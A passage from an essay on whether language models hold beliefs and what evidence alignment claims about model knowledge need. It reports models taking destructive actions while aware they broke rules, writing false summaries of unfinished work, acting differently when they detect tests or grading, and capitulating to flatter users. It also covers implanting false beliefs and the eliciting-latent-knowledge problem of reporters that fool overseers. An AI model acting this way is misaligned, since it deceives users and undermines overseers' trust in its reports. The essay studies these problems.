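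The added condition is less useful for excluding the vast table of actions that could satisfy the theorems about capable agents, because we could predict the table's actions far more easily by attributing beliefs to it than by reading its entries. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* considers both internal representations and dispositions to act in asking whether models have beliefs. A test that required both would exclude the table.

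To predict anything, an interpreter also needs to know how strongly a model believes a claim. Hofweber and colleagues propose asking it whether the claim is true and comparing the probabilities it gives to different replies:

strength of belief = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

where *A* is the total probability of replies that agree and *D* that of replies that disagree. If a model gives 54 percent to forms of "yes", 6 percent to forms of "no" and 40 percent to refusals, it believes the claim to degree 0.54/0.60, or 0.9. They point out that this fails for a model that can lie. It also relies on a single question, and a number that predicted only the answer to that question would hardly deserve the name of belief.

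### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether one number could predict a model's answers to many different questions. They chose three kinds of problem, each with a yes-or-no fact that the model could not know for certain:

- **Medicine.** The model saw the profile of a real patient from a US health survey, and the fact was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease.
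- **A social game.** The model read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The fact was whether a particular player was one.
- **Social science.** The model read about an experiment with two conditions, and the fact was whether the first had produced the higher average result.

There were 500 cases of each kind, and each model answered 16 prompts about every case. Three prompts asked how likely the fact was, either as a number, on a five-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or as a choice among five ranges. The other 13 asked for decisions. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient, and 12 presented four levels of risk in three ways each.

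For example, in one prompt the instruction was to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20 percent. In another, the model could take a bet that would gain 4 points if the patient had the disease and lose 1 point otherwise. In a third, missing a case was four times as bad as screening a healthy person. The right choice is the same in all three. If *p* is the probability of disease, the bet gains 4*p* − (1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive when *p* is above 0.2.

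Smolin and Wilder then supposed that behind all 16 answers to a case lay a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. For each decision prompt, they assumed that

logit *P*(yes) = *α* + *β* logit(*z*)

where logit(*p*) is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and *α* and *β* are numbers fitted to that prompt, with *β* above zero. This last restriction is important. With an arbitrary formula, the digits of a single number could encode any 16 answers, and success would mean nothing. Here a stronger belief always has to make "yes" more likely.

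They fitted the formulas on some cases and tested them on others. In one test they inferred *z* from a model's three statements of probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions. In another they inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the statements. They scored the predictions by *concordance*, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5. For the most capable of the nine models, which included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Allowing two hidden numbers per case, or more flexible curves, brought no detectable improvement.

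A harder test was whether the predictions would transfer to new situations. For this, Smolin and Wilder used one *α* and one *β* for all three ways of presenting a risk, and built in the probability *τ* at which the prompt called for a "yes":

logit *P*(yes) = *α* + *β* (logit(*z*) − logit(*τ*))

Suppose *α* is 0, *β* is 3 and *τ* is 0.2. A model that believes to degree 0.3 that a patient is ill will screen them 83 percent of the time, and one that believes it to degree 0.1 will screen them 8 percent of the time. Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on two presentations and predicted the decisions on the third, did the same with the three kinds of problem, and then did both at once. For the best models, the predictions ranked the decisions almost perfectly and still accounted for roughly 60 to 80 percent of the variation. For weaker models, the predictions were considerably worse than before.

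Weaker models also treated equivalent prompts differently. They often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the same choice in another form, an effect largely absent in the strongest models. The best models could also report their own beliefs well. The probability a model gave when asked captured over 90 percent of the predictive power of all its other answers combined.

These results strongly support interpretationism. They show that the idea of belief is useful for predicting what capable models do, at least when the models face a single decision about a yes-or-no fact. The predictions also carried over from kidney disease to werewolves, which makes them hard to dismiss as curve-fitting.

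These results reveal little about what is inside the models, as Smolin and Wilder acknowledge. The number *z* might correspond to a state that the model forms when it reads the case and uses for every decision. But each model was prompted to reason before answering, so it might instead have worked out the probability afresh 16 times and reached similar results. The method also doesn't distinguish belief from consistent pretence. A model playing a doctor who overdiagnoses kidney disease might produce an equally good *z*. Researchers could look for a direction in the activations that matches *z*, then edit it to see whether all 13 decisions shift together.

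### Implanted facts

Another way to study belief is to try to create one. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims in a model, Llama 3.3 70B, and measured how deeply it came to believe them. They compared three methods:

- **Prompting.** They wrote 20 persuasive instructions for each claim and used the one that worked best.
- **Editing.** They changed the weights directly with a technique designed to replace one stored fact with another.
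- **Synthetic documents.** They trained the model further on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other texts from a world in which the claim was true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

They measured depth in three ways. The first was *generality*, or whether the model applied the claim without being asked about it. A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might have to write the software for a smart oven, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The second was *robustness* to doubt. They told the model that it had recently been trained on something false, asked it to find errors in a text that stated the claim, or had another model argue against it for four turns. The third was whether the model's *internal representations* of the claim resembled those of true statements.

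| Method | Generality | Robustness | Standard truth probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Good | Poor | Mostly reads the claim as true |
| Editing | Poor | Poor | Mostly reads the claim as false |
| Synthetic documents | Good | Good, except for some claims that contradict basic knowledge | Mostly reads the claim as true |

The first row gives a reason to be cautious about probes. A probe trained on general knowledge classified the claim as true and the real fact as false, even though the prompted model often gave up the claim as soon as someone challenged it. The probe may have been detecting what the model treated as true for the conversation, which is closer to supposing than to believing.

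Belief in claims that contradict basic knowledge stayed brittle even after training on documents. One model had learned that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. It used the false law to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This is probably because the true law fits much else the model had learned about orbits, tides and spacecraft, and thousands of documents about one false law cannot change all of that. By contrast, little else depends on whether a certain golfer turned down an offer in 2022. Giving another model up to 1,200 tokens to think critically did not help it notice errors, and its beliefs barely changed.

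Slocum and colleagues also used a stricter probe. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, added 20 topics they had left alone, and looked for any direction that separated the false claims from the true ones. The probe caught most of the false claims, but it missed all of those about events after the model's original training and three of five about plausible earlier events. Catching a claim does not prove the model disbelieves it, because the probe relied partly on how normal a statement seemed, and the synthetic documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web pages do.

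*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers who implant a belief in a model still have to check whether the model holds it, using the same methods they would use for any other belief. The model may instead be playing a role, or it may believe the claim only in some contexts.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a single model on documents about thousands of false claims, with each document preceded by a marked field that stated its claim. They then put new claims in the field and counted how often the model acted on them without mentioning where they came from. On simple questions, this rate rose from 9 percent in the original model to 65 percent after training on 100 claims and 86 percent after 10,000. The new beliefs were weaker when challenged than beliefs produced by training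 on each claim separately.

They also looked for signs of private doubt by translating activations from the middle of the network into words and counting how often terms such as "false" and "wrong" appeared while the model answered. These terms appeared often when the original model was given a false claim, but the trained model processed false claims much as it did true ones.

By most of the tests, the model appears to believe the claim, but only while the claim is in the field. A person who accepted whatever was written on a card, only for as long as it was written there, would seem to be supposing it rather than believing it. Further training that rewarded the model for using a claim without citing the field raised its scores again. Sutradhar and Roger warn that this training makes the scores harder to trust, because they had trained the model on the behaviour they were using as evidence.

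### Core beliefs under pressure

People keep some beliefs even after losing an argument about them. Someone who can't refute a proof that motion is impossible, for example, still believes that things move. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether language models hold any beliefs this firmly. They chose five claims that support much other knowledge or fit closely with it: that the Earth is round, that 2 + 2 = 4, that evolution happened, that astronauts landed on the Moon, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain.

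They challenged these claims without offering evidence against them. They told a model that friends should share beliefs, or argued that its convictions were only statistics and that it could not verify its sources. Each conversation had 20 such challenges, and they ran each conversation five times. All eight models from October 2025 gave way, usually within three to eight turns. Some of their successors from February 2026 resisted the appeals to friendship, but every successor eventually gave way too, mostly to arguments about whether it could know anything. No model kept the claim while admitting that it couldn't answer the argument.

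Sokol and colleagues conclude that the models treated these claims as open to debate and held on to them only as long as they had a reply. But their criterion was very strict. A model failed at a turn if it endorsed the false claim or merely suspended judgement in any of the five runs. A model with an independent 2 percent chance of failing at each turn would fail at least once in 100 turns about 87 percent of the time. They also did not test people the same way, or check whether the models gave up less important claims more easily.

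The debater in Slocum's experiment attacked a particular fact, whereas Sokol's team attacked the model's right to claim any knowledge. Because the tests differed, their results don't show that a model believes an implanted baking temperature more deeply than it believes arithmetic. In some conversations the models were also plainly accommodating the user. One agreed that the Earth is flat after the user asked it to take a risk "just between us". A person might say the same to a friend in distress without believing it. How long a model keeps to its answer therefore depends on its tendency to accommodate users as well as its beliefs. Reading a probe for the Earth's shape before and after the model gave way would help to separate the two.

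### Whose belief it is

A model may output that the Earth is flat at the end of a long conversation, but its weights have not changed, and its answer to the next user will be that the Earth is round. Any change of belief must have happened in something other than the weights, so we need to know what holds the belief.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews the candidates. David Chalmers rejects the model itself, the function that the weights define, because it is an abstract object that never changes during a conversation and behaves too differently from one context to the next. The hardware is no better a candidate, because one conversation may pass through computers in New York, Texas and California, and each computer may serve many conversations at once. Many philosophers therefore prefer the *virtual instance*, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever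 hardware. Chalmers favours the *thread*, which continues even if the company switches to a different model halfway through.

Jonathan Birch denies that anything persists through a conversation in the way a mind does. In his view, only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of the computation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also keeps the results of its earlier processing. When Llama 3 70B predicts the token after the first 100, it can draw on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. The reply is only partly convincing. The model could recompute all those numbers from the transcript, so they contain no extra information, but they do put what the model has already worked out in a form that later steps can use.

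The remaining candidate for the believer is a *persona*, the character that a model adopts. Training a model to write insecure code can make it behave maliciously in unrelated conversations, as if it had taken on a different character, and researchers have found directions in the activations that correspond to such traits. Beckmann and Butlin think the believer could be a persona within a single conversation, or the same persona across every conversation in which the model adopts it. On either view, when a model plays a flat-Earther, that character might believe the Earth is flat, even though the usual assistant does not.

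Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's beliefs depend on the particular conversation. They had two models reason five separate times about each of 30 cases per domain, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning, though answers given after one piece still helped predict decisions made after another. Instances of a model therefore share much of what they believe, but each can also reach its own conclusions.

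The model's own account of what it is would be weak evidence about what the believer is if developers can train it to give any of several answers. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes training models to treat "I" as their weights, a single instance, a whole family of models, a goal or a set of preferences.

The most workable approach is probably to let what counts as the believer depend on the belief. The belief that Vienna is the capital of Austria comes from the weights and is available in almost every conversation. The belief that the user's sister is called Anna belongs to one conversation and disappears with it, unless the system saves a note. A test has to match the believer. Asking the same question in many fresh conversations can show what the weights contribute, but it would miss a conclusion the model reached an hour into a single task.

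## Whether alignment claims need a criterion

AI companies already publish claims about what their models know. Many of these claims appear in *system cards*, documents that describe a new model's abilities and the results of its safety tests. The claims often sound alike, but they depend on different accounts of knowledge and need different evidence.

### Knowledge that a model does not report

In 2026 Anthropic found that its language model Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal states indicated that it was aware these actions were transgressive as it took them.

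For this to be right, the model must represent its action as breaking a rule and take that representation to be true. But a pattern of activations might accompany rule-breaking without representing it. David Chalmers discusses a similar case in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. Researchers found a feature in an earlier Claude model that is active when the model is being sycophantic, but a model can be sycophantic without having a concept of sycophancy.

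Suppose the suspect action is deleting a folder. Researchers could run the task once with the user's permission and once without. If the pattern appears only when permission is missing, it tracks the transgression and not just the deletion. The evidence would be even stronger if the pattern also appeared when the model read about someone else deleting files without permission, because the model would then be doing nothing wrong.

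### Lies about unfinished work

Anthropic also tested whether its models would admit to unfinished work. According to Digital Applied (2026), each model had to summarise a coding session in which tests failed and features were missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2 percent of the time, compared with 6.0 percent for Mythos 5 and 3.7 percent for Opus 4.8.

A false summary is a lie only if the model believes something different, so this claim presupposes an account of belief. The failures were part of the session, but the model may have overlooked them. To check, researchers could give another copy of the model the same session and ask it to list the failed tests. If it lists them correctly, the false summary was probably not an oversight. Other cases are harder to judge. Mythos 5 was more likely to describe a real bug as a design decision than to flag it, and a model might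 believe that description. The fall from 65 to 6 percent still helps people who rely on the summaries, whether or not the false ones were lies.

### Awareness of being tested

Evaluators worry that a model may behave well only because it has noticed a test. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review each test conversation, and a judge then scored the model's awareness of the test from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant internal evidence linked this awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43 percent of conversations, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5.

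*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises these figures for leaving unclear how often the model noticed a test. A conversation scored between 2 and 5 if the model noticed the test but the evidence did not link this to any choice, so the model may have noticed more than 43 percent of the tests. Another criticism is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour. A model might act more cautiously in a test, or more recklessly because it thinks nobody will get hurt, and both would raise the score.

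The scoring rule assumes that knowledge must affect action, but a judge's reading of internal states is weaker evidence of that effect than an intervention. Anthropic intervened on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, the company suppressed internal representations of being tested and studied whether the model behaved differently.

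"Knows" also requires the model's awareness to depend on whether there is a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 percent of conversations from the main set of behavioural tests. Considering a possibility is weaker than believing it. If the same state also appeared in 29 percent of ordinary conversations, it would not help distinguish them from tests. If it appeared in only 2 percent of them, and half of all conversations were tests, a conversation where it appeared would have a 94 percent chance of being a test. Evaluators therefore need figures from real use as well as from tests.

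Digital Applied reports that in coding tasks with a strong temptation to game the grader, about 24 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes showed hidden awareness of grading. This awareness affected how the model presented its work, for example by leading it to add hedges, but not the code itself. The finding is more useful than a frequency alone because it identifies what the awareness changed.

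### Removed facts and models for planning

Developers may want to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. The usual evidence for success is that the model stops giving the right answers, but the knowledge could remain if the network stores a fact in several places or can retrieve it in several ways.

Chalmers illustrates the difficulty with a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues. They disrupted a model's activations for the words "The Eiffel Tower" so that it no longer completed a sentence about the tower's location with "Paris". They then restored the original activations layer by layer to see which ones brought "Paris" back. After they edited an important middle layer, the model placed the tower in Rome and advised people to fly there to see it. But it did not name the Eiffel Tower when prompted for a tower in Rome. Edits of this kind also seemed to affect "cheese" and the French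 "fromage" separately. In 2025 tests of implanted facts, Slocum and colleagues similarly found that direct edits to the weights generalised poorly.

A claim that knowledge has been removed needs the usability account, with a stated limit on how hard someone may try to recover that knowledge. Suppose developers remove 100 unrelated facts, and the model then scores no better than chance on all of them. Researchers could retrain it on 50 of the facts and test it on the other 50. If it now gets 40 of those right, most of the removed facts were still in the weights, because the retraining data did not include the facts being tested.

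The claim that a model understands its environment well enough to plan fits the action account best, and it does not require the model to believe anything. The 2026 experiments on taxi routes offer unusually good evidence for such a claim, because editing the taxi's position on the network's internal map changed its turns as predicted. But the network did not use its map reliably enough to plan every trip.

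### Eliciting latent knowledge

The hardest claims to check concern *latent knowledge*, which is what a model knows about matters its questioners cannot observe. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that operates the defences of a vault containing a diamond, while the owner watches through a camera. Part of the system, the *predictor*, uses recent footage to predict what the camera would show if the system took a given sequence of actions. The system then searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of these actions protect the diamond, but others might replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera.

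If the predictor correctly predicts that a hacked camera will keep showing a diamond, it seems to know about the hacking. To extract this knowledge, Christiano and colleagues consider adding a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal states and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They would train the reporter on simple cases where people are sure of the answer and hope that it also answers honestly in harder ones.

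Training might produce either of two very different reporters:

- **The direct translator** converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond and checks whether that point is inside the vault.
- **The human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions. It gives the right answer whenever people can tell what happened, and says the diamond is safe whenever the tampering would fool them.

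Both reporters get every training question right. Better data would help only up to a point. Suppose people could think of 100 security flaws in the camera. A human operator exploits flaw 9 and then labels the footage, while an observer considers only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that copied the observer would mislabel the footage, so training would discourage it. But a reporter that checked for all 100 flaws would get every label right and still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

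Favouring the simplest reporter might make things worse. Christiano and colleagues give a Game of Life example in which the predictor tracks every cell, but people see only the number of live cells in each large block. People think in terms of objects that follow rules such as "moves diagonally". The direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object. If the patterns are large enough, storing them takes more space than storing the rules people use, so the human simulator is simpler.

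Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* include a proposal to compare two situations with identical footage, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. The human simulator would give the same answer in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter might earn that reward by responding to some other difference between the situations.

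Christiano and colleagues also need a way to tell when a model knows that its answer is wrong. They think a model is most likely to know this when it correctly predicts an event's observable consequences but denies that the event occurred. This view is close to the action account and has a similar weakness. The predictor might have learned only that certain actions lead to footage of a diamond, and might not represent the theft.

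### Honesty and truthfulness

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize this problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent an agent's situation as a network of variables, with arrows showing which variables influence which. Some variables are the agent's decisions, and one is its score. The agent has a *subjective model*, its own version of this network, which may be wrong. If a variable is latent for the developers, their feedback can't depend on it directly.

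Suppose someone asks about a variable *Y* and the agent answers *y*. The answer is *truthful* if *Y* really is *y*. It is *honest* if *y* is the agent's best guess, that is, if

*P*ₐ(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ *P*ₐ(*Y* = *ŷ* | *o*)

for every possible answer *ŷ*, where *o* is what the agent has observed and *P*ₐ is the probability according to its subjective model.

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a football referee who relies on linesmen to judge whether a player is offside. The linesmen are right 99 percent of the time, and a referee who passes on one of their mistakes is honest but not truthful. Another referee wrongly thinks the linesmen have taken bribes and overrules a correct call. This referee is also honest, but the mistake comes from a faulty picture of the world rather than faulty information.

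Friedl and colleagues prove that honest answers and truthful answers are the same for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations determine the answer. Developers might therefore hope to produce an honest agent by rewarding true answers to questions they can check.

### Code that the engineer cannot check

They explain why this may fail with the example of an agent that learns to say whether code is correct. A human engineer labels the training examples and gets every label right. Later, the agent meets code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. With invented probabilities, the agent's view of three programs might be:

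| | Working code | Obvious bug | Hidden bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the code is correct | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Probability that the engineer will call it correct | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Honest answer | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Answer that matches the engineer | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |

An agent that always gives the last row's answer is an *evaluation simulator*, a general version of the human simulator. If training includes only the first two kinds of code, the simulator and the honest agent behave identically.

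The situation is worse if the engineer makes predictable mistakes during training. Suppose 10 of 1,000 training programs have a kind of bug that the engineer always misses. The evaluation simulator can match all 1,000 labels, while the honest agent matches only 990. Friedl and colleagues prove that every agent that does as well as possible in such a setting is dishonest. Random mistakes do less harm because the agent can't predict them, so its best guess about the label is still the same as its best guess about the code.

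The main theorem covers feedback that is always correct during training but would be wrong somewhere else. For example, one score could reward true answers and another could reward matching the engineer. Both scores favour the same answers on the training code, so an agent that maximises the second score on all possible code also does perfectly in training. If the training method might produce any agent that does perfectly, it might produce this one, which labels code with hidden bugs as correct.

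The theorem rules out certainty of success, but success remains possible. It gives no probability that training will produce an evaluation simulator, and it assumes that the training method has no bias among agents that perform equally well. Real training methods do have biases, though the Game of Life example shows that these could favour the wrong agent. The theorem also does not rule out methods that use more than behaviour, such as feedback based on an agent's internal states.

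### Beliefs about the same variables

The definition of honesty requires the agent to have a probability for *Y*, the variable the question is about. Friedl and colleagues ensure this by assuming that the agent's subjective model contains the same variables as the real environment. They also assume that each question refers clearly to one of these variables.

A real code checker might have no variable for whether code is correct. It might only represent which inputs crash a program, how long it takes to run and what reviewers will say about it. If a program crashes only on inputs that nobody will ever use, there may be no fact about whether the checker believes it is correct, so answering yes or no would be neither honest nor dishonest. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which is serious because *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, identifies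 mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

However, the main argument does not depend on this assumption. Two ways of answering can agree on all the training code and disagree later, whatever is inside the agent. The assumption is needed only to call one of them honest. The result that behavioural feedback can't guarantee the right agent is therefore more secure than the description of the right agent.

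### Reasons to want a criterion

An agent that calls buggy code correct may believe the code works and be trying to tell the truth, or it may believe the code is faulty and be trying to agree with the engineer. In the first case it needs to get better at programming, and in the second it needs different incentives. Its answers may not show which case applies. Richens and Everitt's theorem can't tell us either, because it recovers an agent's model of the world only if we already know the agent's goal. "Honest" has no fixed meaning here unless developers say what would make one of these beliefs the agent's own.

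Developers could look inside the agent, but they would need to know what they had found. Suppose one probe reads whether the code works and another reads whether the engineer will approve it. The two probes agree on every program the engineer can check, so accuracy can't show which is which. An account based on use suggests changing the state that each probe reads and observing the model's predictions. Changing a state that represents whether the code works should change what the model predicts will happen when the program runs, while changing one that represents approval should change what it predicts the engineer will say. This test would help validate a probe for cases where nobody knows the right label.

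Chalmers goes further and argues that researchers should try to record an AI system's *propositional attitudes*, such as believing or supposing that something is the case, or wanting it to be. He calls this *thought logging*. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80 percent confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

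The kind of attitude matters as much as its content. A system that believes lenders often refuse loans to a certain group is very different from one that has this as a goal. A list of active concepts would not show this difference, and might not even distinguish "kill humans" from "don't kill humans".

Existing methods provide only parts of such a log. In 2024 Jiahai Feng and colleagues made probes more flexible by finding names and countries separately, then detecting which name the model had linked to which country. This let them read off propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy." A model's written reasoning is already in sentences, but it is often an inaccurate or incomplete account of how the model reached its answer.

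Chalmers accepts that nobody has a complete theory of which physical states amount to which attitudes, and expects a good theory to draw on both information and use. He also suggests defining attitudes broadly enough to avoid the question of whether machines have minds, so that even a thermostat has a goal and represents the temperature. This definition is sensible for a log of a system's attitudes, but it makes the criterion too weak to identify a lie, because a thermostat with a faulty sensor displays the wrong temperature without deceiving anyone.

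### Reasons to do without one

The vault's owner mainly wants to know whether the diamond is there. Any signal that reliably revealed a theft would be enough, whether or not it counted as a belief. Abram Demski's own theory of meaning depends on what a process optimised a symbol to reflect, but he thinks that for latent knowledge, we plausibly care about raw informational content.

If Demski's suggestion means mutual information, it requires too little. The owner can already see the footage and the planned actions. Once training is over, the predictor computes its internal states from those same inputs, so by the data processing inequality the states carry no more information about the diamond than the owner already has. The owner lacks a form of the information that people can use. Friedl and colleagues describe a similar case, a drone that sends its operator the raw readings from its laser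 scanner. The operator has all the data but can't interpret it, while the drone can work out the shapes of the objects around it. Demski's suggestion is more convincing if it means usable information.

Risk assessments can also rely on behaviour. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. That judgement didn't require a theory of belief, and neither does studying whether models are aware of tests. Anthropic wants Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is in a test. Suppose a model takes harmful actions in 2 percent of tests, and in 5 percent when researchers suppress its representation of being tested. The first figure is then probably too low, whether or not the evaluators call that representation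 knowledge. Chalmers agrees that algorithmic explanations will often predict behaviour better than explanations based on beliefs, though he thinks they may not tell us why the system acted.

This approach works less well where nobody can check the answers. Like the human simulator, a signal might reveal every theft in the test cases and then fail when a thief uses a new method. Developers need a reason to expect the signal to keep working. They could find one in how the network uses the signal, and also in why training kept it. But they can study these facts without deciding whether they amount to a belief.

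### Different criteria for different claims

The criterion should probably depend on the claim. Claiming that a model lied requires a criterion for belief, but claiming that it contains a useful map does not. Christiano and colleagues take a similarly practical approach by restricting their problem to clear questions with plainly wrong answers, and they argue that solving this narrow version may be enough to deploy AI safely. A criterion that handles clear cases can be useful even if philosophers still disagree about harder ones like the frog.

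It also matters whether the evidence is supposed to raise an alarm or to reassure people:

| Concern | Enough to raise an alarm | Needed for reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| The model hides what it knows | A probe finds relevant information that its answers leave out | Powerful readers find nothing relevant, or the model reports what they find |
| The model lies | Its statement contradicts something it had just read | It acts on what it says, even when nobody is checking |
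| The model behaves well only in tests | An internal state separates tests from real use | Suppressing or strengthening that state leaves its behaviour unchanged |
| Dangerous knowledge remains | One rephrased question brings the answer back | Determined retraining on related facts does not bring it back |
| The model can plan dangerous actions | It reaches some difficult goals in a simulation | It fails at such goals even with extra tools and training |

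A warning that a system may be dangerous can use a weak sense of "know", because a false alarm usually leads only to further investigation. A claim that the system is safe requires a stronger one, since a mistake could put a dangerous system into use.

Developers should also state their criterion before they run a test. Otherwise they could count any trace of information as knowledge when they want to show that a model understands its task, but require a firm belief when someone accuses the model of lying. Anthropic's published scale for test awareness is a good example. It defined a score of 6 by a link to a concrete choice, so cheema could point out that the effect on behaviour was missing.
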